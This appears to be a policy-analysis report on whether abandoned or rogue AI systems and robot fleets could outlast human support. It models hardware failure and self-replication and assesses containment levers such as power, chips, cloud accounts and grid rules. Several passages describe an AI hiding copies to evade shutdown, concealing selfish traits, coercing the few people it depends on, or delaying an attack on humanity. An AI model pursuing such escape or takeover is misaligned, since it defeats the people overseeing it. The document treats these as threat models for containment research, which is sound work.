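A large AI model would be easier to notice than Conficker, which ran inconspicuously on ordinary computers. But Conficker was easier to remove because its makers had abandoned it, so nobody was changing it to get around the clean-up.

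### Abandoned robots and Florida's pythons

In *Python Hunting* (2025), Stone and Stone compare abandoned robots with the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes. The pythons multiplied and ate so many native animals that raccoon numbers fell by about 99%. Nobody knows who released the snakes, so Florida has nobody to sue. Stone and Stone argue that robots could cause a similar problem if they keep working after their owners die, move away or go out of business. One example is a driverless taxi that pays for its charging with its fares.

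People could stop that taxi by refusing to sell it electricity, if they could identify it. Many of Stone and Stone's proposals would help them identify it, such as licensing the designers, makers and owners of risky robots and giving each robot a registered tag.

Their most useful proposal is a test of whether an owner still controls a robot. A regulator could ask the owner to give the robot an instruction, and treat the robot as abandoned if it did not comply in time. This resembles Galaxy 15's timer, except that a missing response would alert the regulator instead of stopping the machine. The test could reveal a lost robot early, when eradication campaigns have the best chance of success.

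Stone and Stone also want owners to pay a fee in advance to fund a bounty. An owner who disposed of a robot properly would get some or all of the fee back. If the owner abandoned it, the money would go to whoever captured the robot. Each bounty would come from the fee paid for that robot, so nobody could profit from building robots just to hand them in.

But the fees might not cover the hardest captures. The last five goats on Raoul Island cost $10,000 each to remove, according to Bomford and O'Brien. If owners had paid $500 for each of 100 abandoned robots, the fund would contain $50,000, enough to capture only five at that price.

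The comparison with pythons is also discouraging for their plan. Florida pays its hunters an hourly wage plus at least $50 for each python over four feet long, and Stone and Stone concede that people seem to be losing. They blame this partly on the state, which did not require tags or set money aside before the snakes escaped. They may be right, but tags only help with robots whose makers and owners obey the law.

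The plan would also do little about software. Stone and Stone recognise that anyone can copy an open-source system, but licensing manufacturers would not remove files that people had already downloaded. They leave out abandoned military equipment, which could be the most dangerous kind, because they presume the laws of war would cover it. One of the authors is general counsel of an AI security company, which might benefit from stricter rules.

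### Learning to avoid removal

Animals can become harder to remove during a campaign, as the goats on Raoul Island did. Inherited resistance to poison has the same effect, because a larger share of the survivors are resistant after each round of poisoning. Something similar can happen with software, because the copies that survive a scan are the ones the scanner does not recognise.

Exact copies of a program do not vary, however, which may help people trying to remove them. A method that works on one copy should work on every other copy it can reach, though a method that fails on one will probably fail on the rest.

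Goats that survive a hunt learn about hunters, but they cannot warn goats on other islands. A capable AI system might read about a campaign to shut it down before the campaign started, then hide copies of itself or change its behavior. It might also pass what it had learned to every other copy at once. Pest managers have never faced a target that could do this, so their success rates are a poor guide to the outcome of a campaign against such a system.

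People could also change machines in ways that they cannot change animals. A robot's maker might send every unit an update that limits its speed or makes it return to a depot. Pest managers cannot redesign the goats already on an island, though they can choose better traps.

### Would AI systems evolve?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition could make AI systems selfish even if nobody wanted this. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their features, and that some features lead to more successors. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions as companies copy the designs that work best. An agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may win more business. Successful agents might also convince people that off switches are a liability,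 or become so important to power grids and banks that nobody is willing to shut them down. This could happen quickly, since several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many obedient dogs. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich considered those systems domesticated. That doesn't make them safe, because people also breed dogs to fight and could select AI systems for use as weapons.

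Hendrycks's argument is stronger where the people choosing between AI systems cannot see the traits that matter. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so the hiding does not explain how selection would make it selfish. Their objection is fair, but it would not help anyone who had to switch off such a system. It is also weaker if companies let AI systems decide which successors to build.

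Both sides agree about the most dangerous case. Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection could make AI systems a grave danger if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Müller warns that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry's reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), argues that an ecosystem scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

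A comment under one of Boudry's essays points out that computer worms and viruses have spread without supervision since the 1980s and have not taken over the internet. This is only weak evidence about AI systems that could evolve, because most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich note. The Conficker worm changed when its makers released new versions and stopped changing when they abandoned it, but it did not have to evolve to remain on nearly a million machines after six years.

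## Would machines with their own energy last without people?

A machine that gathers its own energy still wears out. If people abandoned a fleet of solar-powered robots, the robots would keep working until their batteries, motors and chips failed. The fleet could outlast its parts only if the working robots could repair or replace the broken ones.

### A fleet with nobody to look after it

Suppose people stop supporting a fleet of N₀ machines. Let m be the rate at which machines fail, as a fraction of the fleet per year, and r the rate at which the fleet makes and installs replacements without people. As long as the machines have energy, the number still working after t years is

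N(t) = N₀ × exp((r − m) × t)

A fleet that depends on people for power stops when its stored energy runs out, so r and m hardly affect how long it lasts. A humanoid robot would last a few hours, and a data centre with full diesel tanks a day or two.

If the fleet has its own energy but no replacements, r is zero. With m at 0.1, half the machines are left after 7 years, and a fleet of 1,000 shrinks to one machine in about 69 years.

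If r is at least as large as m, the fleet can last indefinitely, and if r is larger, it grows.

A fleet therefore needs two things to last without people: its own energy supply, which lets it run for years instead of hours, and the ability to replace failed equipment without human help, which removes the time limit. Robots that could build perfect copies of themselves would still stop in a power cut if they ran on the public grid. Solar panels and batteries also fail, so a fleet that cannot replace them eventually loses its energy supply.

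A fleet just short of the replacement threshold can last for centuries, so people could not get rid of it by waiting for it to break down. With m at 0.1 and r at 0.08, for example, 1,000 machines take about 345 years to fall to one.

People could also remove machines. If they do so at a rate c, the fleet shrinks whenever

c > r − m

If r is 0.15 and m is 0.1 per year, removing machines at a rate of 0.05 per year only stops the fleet from growing. A rate of 0.5 per year reduces 1,000 machines to one in about 15 years.

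In practice, a team of a given size can remove only a fixed number of machines a year, k, however large the fleet is. It can eliminate the fleet only if the fleet starts with fewer than k / (r − m) machines. At the same rates, a team that removes 100 machines a year would eliminate a fleet of 1,000 in about 14 years, but a fleet of 3,000 would keep growing. Acting early therefore matters, as it does in pest control.

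The model assumes that old machines are no more likely to fail than new ones. If every machine wore out after exactly seven years, a fleet without replacements would be gone in seven years, whereas in the model some machines survive for decades. The model also assumes that a small fleet replaces its losses as easily as a large one. But a few dozen robots might be unable to keep a factory running, and r would then collapse once the fleet shrank below some size, much as an Allee effect wipes out a sparse animal population. Finally, the model assumes that the last machine is as easy to find as the first, which would make removal look easier than it is.

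### How quickly the hardware fails

Some of the best data on AI chip failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Together, that is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Counting all causes, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

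Many faults can be fixed without new parts. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running language models on 128 second-hand GPUs. Of 58 incidents, only eight required a new part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. A restart fixed most of the others, and software can restart a machine without a person.

*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives figures that show how much Meta's clusters depend on repair. A tray holding two GPUs runs for an average of 20,000 hours between faults, and a repair takes 24 hours on average. With repairs, about one tray in 800 is out of action at any moment. If neither people nor machines repaired them, half would be out of action after 19 months.

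| Hardware | Failure rate m, per year | Half left without repair after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip and its memory | 0.09 | 7.6 years | Derived from DatacenterDynamics |
| Second-hand cluster, parts replaced per GPU | 0.06 | 11 years | *DumpsterCluster* |
| Tray with two GPUs | 0.44 | 1.6 years | Derived from Quirk and colleagues |
| Hardware in IBM's AI clusters | 0.24–0.60 | 1.2–2.9 years | Derived from *ReviveMoE* (2026) |

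These rates measure different things. IBM reported that 2–5% of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Meta's figures include faults that a restart can clear. If 14% of the tray faults needed a new part, as in the second-hand cluster, the tray's rate would fall from 0.44 to 0.06. Half of the AI hardware people abandoned might therefore take anywhere from one to eleven years to fail.

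Losing a few chips also disrupts some kinds of work more than others. Chips that train a large model work in step, so one failure can halt the whole job. *ReviveMoE* mentions that Meta spent 56% of the training time for an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures. Computers that each run their own copy of a finished model can fail one by one without stopping the rest.

Solar panels last much longer than chips. They typically lose about half a percent of their output a year, and makers commonly guarantee them for 25 years or more. Home storage batteries usually come with a ten-year guarantee. Panels and batteries wear out gradually, so the model's constant failure rate fits them less well. In a solar-powered computer, the battery or chips would probably fail while the panels still worked, as the battery did on the satellite OSCAR 7.

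Humanoid robots are too new to have a long reliability record. Any one of many parts can stop a robot by failing, so the robot's failure rate is the sum of the rates for those parts. If a robot needs seven parts and each fails at a rate of 0.1 a year, the robot fails at a rate of 0.7 a year, and half of an abandoned fleet would stop working within a year.

Spares delay the decline, but not for long. The second-hand cluster included 10% extra capacity. If a tenth of the machines fail each year, those spares last about a year.

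AI has begun to take over part of the repair work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines in Google's data centres. It reduced downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on those with Google's own AI chips. Replacing the faulty part is a separate, physical job.

### Sources and sinks

Ecologists use a similar distinction for animals. In *Sources, sinks, and population regulation* (1988), H. Ronald Pulliam called a habitat a source if more animals are born there than die, and a sink if more die than are born. A population in a sink survives only because animals keep arriving from a source. Hull, Morzillo and Liu describe this as the 1988 paper's central message in *Impact of a classic paper by H. Ronald Pulliam* (2011).

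Robot fleets today are sinks, and the factories that people run are their source. If people deliver I new machines a year, and r is less than m, the fleet settles at

N = I / (m − r)

Suppose a fleet of machines can't build its own replacements. If 10% of the machines fail each year and 100 new ones are delivered, the fleet settles at 1,000 machines. If the deliveries stop, it starts to decline.

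Pulliam showed that most of a population can live in sinks, habitats where deaths exceed births, when the source habitat produces a large surplus. The places with the most animals may therefore contribute nothing to the population's survival. Similarly, a million robots in thousands of warehouses could depend on a handful of factories, and closing those factories would eventually reduce the number of robots more than removing robots from any one warehouse.

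A habitat crowded with newcomers can look like a sink because it has more deaths than births, even though its population would only shrink to a lower, stable level if the newcomers stopped coming. Similarly, a fleet that bought motors only because that was cheaper than making them might look dependent, but it could start making them once the supply ended.

### How much of itself can a factory make?

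Replacing a machine takes parts, and something has to make them. Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own needs that a manufacturing system can meet. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) discusses closure in detail and reports on a 1980 summer study of a factory on the Moon that would use lunar soil to build copies of itself, starting from 100 tons of equipment.

Factories that could copy themselves were attractive because they would increase production quickly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a calculation from an earlier NASA workshop. An ordinary 100-ton factory on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that copied itself would take less than 20. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the plan.

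To copy itself, a factory needs closure in matter, energy and information, which means it can make every part, power the work and control it. It also has to make enough parts, and quickly enough. For a fleet without people, "quickly enough" means r is at least m.

Closing a gap can open new ones. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, it needs a machine that can, and that machine contains parts of its own. Suppose the original design has P kinds of part, and each kind requires on average q new kinds to make it. The total is then

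P + Pq + Pq² + … = P / (1 − q)

as long as q is less than 1. A design with 10,000 kinds of part ends up with 20,000 if q is 0.5, and 100,000 if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends.

NASA's team thought the list of machines needed to make other machines would end, because machines share many parts, such as shafts, motors and wiring. The team also pointed out that the world's industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, although it does so with people involved. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

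NASA's team calculated that a factory on the Moon would have to process most of its soil just to get the last few per cent of the chemical elements it needed. A factory using the same 84 elements as US industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, while a simpler design with 18 elements would need 45. Either factory could get more than 90% of what it needed from 14 kilograms or less. The team therefore suggested it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and send the rest from Earth.

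Engineers call the parts that come from outside "vitamin parts", after the nutrients an animal needs but cannot make. Examples include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Earlier studies found that 90–96% closure was possible for particular kinds of manufacturing in space, though not for factories that copied themselves.

If a fleet can make 96% of each robot but not the chips, its replacement rate r still falls to zero when these "vitamin parts" run out, because a robot does not work without its chips.

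But vitamin parts are often small and easy to store. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots loses 100 a year, and each replacement needs 100 grams of chips. One tonne of chips would last 100 years if the chips stayed usable that long. The fleet could also salvage chips from robots that broke down for other reasons. A well-stocked fleet that couldn't make chips might therefore survive for decades, although it couldn't keep growing for long.

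### Why chips are the hardest part

Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who notes that making a few ounces of microchips requires many tons of machinery. They put the ratio of machinery to product at about 35,000 to one by weight. To make its own chips, a factory would have to copy all that machinery, which itself contains chips.

Freitas and Merkle think the problem would disappear for machines that build with individual atoms. They calculate that a proposed molecular arm could make its own weight in parts in about four seconds. That figure comes from a design on paper, so it offers little guidance about existing factories.

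The knowledge needed to make chips is also hard to copy. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that each step in the supply chain has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world, and that much of what their engineers know is not written down. Other organisations have struggled to reproduce this expertise, even when they had people to learn it.

### Robots that build

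Robots already do some of the heavy work of building solar farms. The US power company AES uses one called Maximo, which lifts solar panels and sets them in place. People still make the panels, bring them to the site, connect the wiring and look after the robot. Maximo speeds up installation, but it does not enable robots to build an energy supply on their own.

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that could add and replace parts. The parts were identical motorised bars, each 28 centimetres long, with magnets at both ends. Each bar could lengthen by about half. Three bars joined into a triangle and three others into a star. The two shapes then combined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster going downhill.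 In another test, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it had found.

In these experiments, people made the bars, charged the batteries and controlled the robots from a keyboard. They also built a course with a ledge and an obstacle placed where the folding step was more likely to succeed.

Wyder and colleagues' robots assembled parts but did not make any. The mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-copying machines in the 1940s and 1950s, noted that copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. NASA gives the example of a robot that only has to put a fuse into another robot to finish it. The bars used by Wyder and colleagues already contain the motors, batteries and electronics, which are the hardest parts to make.

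Swapping parts could still make a fleet last much longer, even if no new parts were made. Suppose each robot needs seven parts, and each part fails at a rate of 0.1 a year. Without swapping, half the robots stop within a year. If they could take working parts from broken robots, the number of complete robots would fall only as fast as the number of working parts, and half would be left after 7 years.

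### Five years or fifty?

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for complete independence from people. She defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have crossed both the energy and the replacement thresholds.

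Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten, by early 2036. She expected AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they could, because they could then produce more for less money. Passing the test depends on what people have automated as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, even a very capable AI system might not be able to keep them running long enough to build the robots it needed.

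She later debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of the disagreement is about whether humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence or their bodies. Cotra thinks the main limit is intelligence, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks their hands are far inferior to human hands and that the robots are too expensive to repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot is no use to a business if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

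In the fleet model, Lee's example would be a failure rate of about 52 a year per robot. Without repairs, 1,000 such robots would fall to one in seven weeks. Better software could help the robots fix each other, but it would not make a worn motor last longer. Evidence for Cotra's view should therefore include robots lasting for years, as well as doing more tasks.

Lee also cited his experience with Starship's small delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had reported on them and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They worked well, but the company grew more slowly than he expected. He thinks that even after someone builds a good humanoid prototype, it would take another 10–20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

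They disagreed about unwritten knowledge too. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems to do the industry's work, because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for the chip factories than for the many less profitable trades that supply them.

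Cotra guessed that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. She thinks the number could plausibly fall to thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee expects it to stay much higher because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered around the world, and someone has to be there to do them, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra thinks the number matters because an AI system could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than tens of millions.

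Cotra has since proposed intermediate steps in Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when removing all the people would no longer stop output, and "parity" when removing the AI would do more harm than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise without people. Adequacy in making AI hardware would mean only that r was above zero. If r were still below m, the machines would make some replacements but still die out.

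Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably outperform every human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s, and might control the whole process of making its own chips a year or two later. People who expect slower change point out that electricity, television and computers did not raise economic growth above about 2% a year in the richest countries. Those who expect faster change point to the earlier Industrial Revolution, when growth did speed up. Cotra's ten-year forecast requires AI to break the more recent pattern, and such forecasts have often been too early, as with Lee's robots.

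### Would an AI that killed everyone survive?

AI Impacts published a post arguing that an AI system with long-term goals would be foolish to kill everyone, because it would soon die too. The post replies to *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. If that happened in something like today's world, the power grid would fail without its workers. The AI's GPUs would need replacing after about 5–7 years, and nobody would be left to make new ones.

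Even if the AI system believed it could do all this work itself, it could not be sure without practising, and people would probably notice it practising how to make chips or run a power grid. It could try to control the people who already had the skills, but it would have to win over many of them in many countries.

Readers raised several objections when the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). One replied that an AI system capable of killing everyone at once could also foresee this problem and solve it first. Others suggested that it might keep some people alive to do the work, find a simpler way to make computers, or have enough automated industry to spend years learning the rest.

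By this argument, a capable AI system has a reason to delay an attack, but not to rule one out. A system that miscalculates could also attack too early. One reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, because the system would do enormous damage and then break down with nobody left to maintain it.

Energy self-sufficiency would weaken the argument but not defeat it. An AI system that relied on the public grid would have days or weeks to replace the people who run the grid. One with its own solar panels and batteries would have years to learn how to make new chips before its own wore out. The number of years depends on how chips age. If they fail at random at a rate of 0.09 a year, a system that started with a million would still have 10,000 after about 50 years. If nearly all of them wear out by the seventh year, the system has seven years to learn how to replace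 them.

### How fast could robots multiply?

A fleet that crossed the replacement threshold might still grow slowly. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tries to estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

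They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, and this might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. In the third, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can. People are still essential in the first stage, so an AI system that controlled the economy then could not yet survive without them.

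One of their estimates starts from US manufacturing, which adds about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce the value of their own buildings and equipment. They think AI management could shorten this to a year or less. For another estimate, they divide the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, by the $240,000 of work it might do in a year. That gives five months, which they lengthen because new factories take time and money to build. The main text gives about a year for the first doubling, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

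Both methods compare sums of money, so they assume that a factory can exchange what it makes for whatever it needs. People who run a car factory can sell cars to buy machine tools, but a population of machines on its own would have to make the tools and the chips inside them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow kind of equipment could hold back all the others.

If robots did double every year, people would have to remove half of them each year to stop the fleet from growing. That is slightly more than the 43% that hunters have to kill to hold down feral goat numbers. If doubling took two years, removing 29% a year would be enough. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, and use animals to judge how fast it could get. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions. If robots ever matched that, people would have to remove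 half the fleet every six weeks.

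## Which kinds of dependence keep containment feasible?

A fleet of robots with its own solar panels would still need chips, spare parts and, for now, people to repair it. Humans could withhold any of these, but some kinds of dependence allow a faster shutdown than others. Closing a gas valve can stop a gas-powered data centre within hours, while a ban on chip sales might take years to do so.

### Six conditions for real control

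Past cases involving invasive species, diseases, satellites and data centres suggest that a dependence gives people real control when it meets six conditions. The list is this report's own synthesis, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. The system needs the resource to keep working, as cane toads in dry country need water.
2. The resource has no substitute. Guinea worm is hard to eradicate partly because it can live in dogs as well as people.
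3. The resource is excludable. People can close a pipeline that serves one data centre without cutting off anyone's heating.
4. The system cannot store enough to outlast the response. Spain's main data centres had enough diesel to run through a 16-hour blackout.
5. The resource comes from few sources, and people can see them. The planned barrier against cane toads covers about 150 locations, while a city's rats have countless places to eat.
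6. The system cannot easily adapt to do without the resource. Bacteria that engineers had made dependent on an artificial amino acid still needed it after 100 days of evolution.

A substitute is available straight away, whereas adapting takes time. A data centre with diesel generators already has a substitute for the grid, while one whose owner spends two years building a gas plant has adapted.

A dependence that fails a single condition can be useless for containment. A solar-powered robot needs sunlight, for example, but nobody can withhold it. The conditions also don't cover whether people are willing to use their control.

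How much storage is too much depends on how quickly the danger grows. Let a be the time officials take to decide and act, s the system's storage time, and d the time before the harm becomes irreversible. Withholding the resource works in time only if

a + s < d

If officials take six hours to cut grid power to a data centre that has 24 hours of diesel, its computers stop after 30 hours. That is soon enough to stop a fraud that would take months, but too late if the system can copy itself to another country in an afternoon.

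### Nine dependences compared

The table applies the six conditions to a large AI system in a data centre, except for the sunlight row, which is about a solar-powered machine. "Yes" means the condition helps people keep control. The ratings are rough judgements about current technology.

| Resource | Needed | No substitute | Excludable | Hard to store | Few, visible sources | Hard to adapt | Time to take effect |
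|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 12–48 hours |
| Delivered fuel | Yes | Partly | Yes | Gas yes, diesel partly | Gas yes, diesel no | Partly | Hours for gas, days for diesel |
| Sunlight | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Nobody can withhold it |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Years |
| Spare parts | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Months to years |
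| Network access | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Seconds |
| Money for rented computing | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | When the balance runs out |
| Human labour | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Days to years |
| Permission codes that expire | Yes, on chips built to need them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Days |

Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because it can switch to diesel generators or a private gas plant. Gas is easier to cut off than diesel because it arrives through a pipeline and is hard to store, while diesel can come by road from many suppliers. To cut off a machine's solar power, people have to reach its panels.

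Cutting network access works fastest, because nobody can store a connection. It would stop an AI system from serving customers, directing distant robots or sending out copies of itself. But the computers would keep running, and robots that had already received instructions could carry them out. A site might have a satellite or mobile link as well as its cables.

Spare parts are easy to hoard or salvage. A manufacturer can refuse to sell a customer an unusual motor, but so many sellers stock ordinary bearings and cables that a determined buyer will find some.

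AI's strongest dependence at present may be on human labour, if Cotra is right that it relies on tens of millions of people. But no one could persuade them all to stop work at once, and most of them also supply everyone else with food, fuel and electricity.

Cotra's point that a few thousand people would be easier to coerce than tens of millions also complicates the condition about few sources, because having few sources helps only as long as people control them. If five factories make a vital part, a government can cut off the supply by closing them, but an AI system could secure it by gaining influence over them.

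### Chips over years, power within hours

Advanced chips depend on unusually few suppliers. Making them requires machines that print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines, and its newest model costs more than 60 billion yen, according to *次の10年もASML「1強」* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA. According to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), customers are eager to secure orders for 2030 and are likely to want more machines in 2027 and 2028 than ASML can supply. A company that lost its place in the queue could not easily buy the same equipment elsewhere.

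Advanced chips also come from only a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, notes that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced production.

Governments already make use of dependence on imported chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and exports of ASML's EUV machines are also controlled. Smuggling weakens these controls because a seller cannot tell where a chip goes after its first delivery.

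The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to track where advanced chips are. They could use inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that it could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing.

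Tracking by signal works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggled chip on another continent could not reply that fast. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

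None of this stops chips that are already installed. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025). Some last longer. Goedecke cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which went into production in 2020.

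Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Fortune (2025) reports that investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate their chips' depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears overstated. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a company might replace working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity, so a site with limited power earns more by switching.

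That argument is about when a chip stops being profitable. An AI system outside human control might have no reason to care about profit, and could keep using old chips until they broke.

A ban on new chips would still reduce such a system's relative power. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the rest of the world's capacity keeps growing at that rate, the relative capacity of a group of computers that gets no new chips falls to 38% of its original level after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. But the ban wouldn't stop what the system can already do. If its chips fail at 9% a year, about three-quarters of them still work after three years.

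Unlike withholding chips, cutting power stops old and new chips alike within hours or days, but they work again as soon as the power returns. Over several years this control weakens, because the owner can build a gas plant or a solar farm much more easily than a chip factory. Withholding chips is useless in an emergency, but it is a much stronger way than withholding power to limit how many computers a dangerous system could ever use.

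Control over chips may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology. Better software also lets people do more with fewer or older chips. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

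### Agents that pay for their own computing

An AI agent on rented computers depends on somebody paying the bill. In principle, it could pay the bill itself with money from its work. If it has a balance B, spends c a day on computing and earns e a day, it can continue for

t = B / (c − e)

days. An agent with $300 that spends $30 a day and earns $20 has 30 days left. At $30 a day or more, it need never run out. This has the same form as the energy balance of a solar-powered robot, with money in place of electricity.

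The agent would still depend on people, who could refuse its money. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, and Ansari rates suspension as one of the few forms of control that already work. A suspension affects only one customer, so it does much less harm than cutting power to the building.

Cloud companies have difficulty knowing which account to suspend. A customer can move to a company in another country or spread the work over several companies so that no single account looks large. Many proposals would therefore require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, as banks do. Cloud companies still cannot shut down computers that customers own.

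Such checks would take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and a person could still open an account on an agent's behalf. The company could reduce this burden by counting only the hours of chip time each customer uses and asking questions above a high limit. Small customers would notice nothing, and the company would not have to look at anyone's data or software. But a small model can run below any such limit, so this would mainly help with large systems.

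### Regulating AI through its electricity

Governments regulate electricity much more closely than software. Horn, a specialist in electricity grids, argues that this makes the grid a promising place for AI safety policy. Supporters of the idea want to use the existing permit and connection process in three ways:

- **Disclosure:** the owner of a large new data centre would report who its main customers are, whether it trains or runs the most capable AI models, and how it can shut down.
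- **Conditional connection:** the site would get power, or get it sooner, only if independent auditors confirmed those reports and tested the shutdown equipment.
- **Curtailment:** officials could order the site to reduce its power use or stop in an emergency.

Governments and utilities already restrict large electricity users for other purposes. Ireland's grid operator has restricted new data centres around Dublin, and Singapore lifted a ban on them only after introducing strict efficiency standards, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). In Québec, cryptocurrency miners pay a special electricity rate, and the utility can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Texas's SB 6 requires switches that allow similar cuts, but none of these rules depends on whether an AI system is dangerous.

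Disclosure could be useful even if nobody cut the power. An official who knows that a building houses a hospital's records as well as an AI model can ask the owner to move one of them in advance, which would make a shutdown less disruptive.

The most serious objection is that stricter conditions would encourage owners to leave the grid, as the Texas rules may already do. To address this, supporters suggest applying the same conditions to private generation, backup power and fuel contracts. That would work better for gas than for solar power, because a regulator can require a valve on a pipeline. It would not work against an owner who moved to a country without such rules.

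The people who run grids also know little about AI. Supporters propose that they should only operate the switch, while an AI safety or security agency decides when to use it. Utilities often handle building safety this way, waiting for an inspector's approval before connecting a new building. Grid operators and the agency would need to rehearse together so that both know before an emergency who gives the order.

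A few months' delay would also be expensive for an honest operator with billions of dollars of idle chips, and an emergency cut could interrupt service to customers who had nothing to do with the danger. A government could also use the reports to spy on companies, or use the switch against a news site or a political opponent. Limiting how long an order lasts, keeping a public record of each order and having a court review it later would make abuse harder. These safeguards would not stop a government that controlled its courts, but such a government can usually cut off a building's electricity already.

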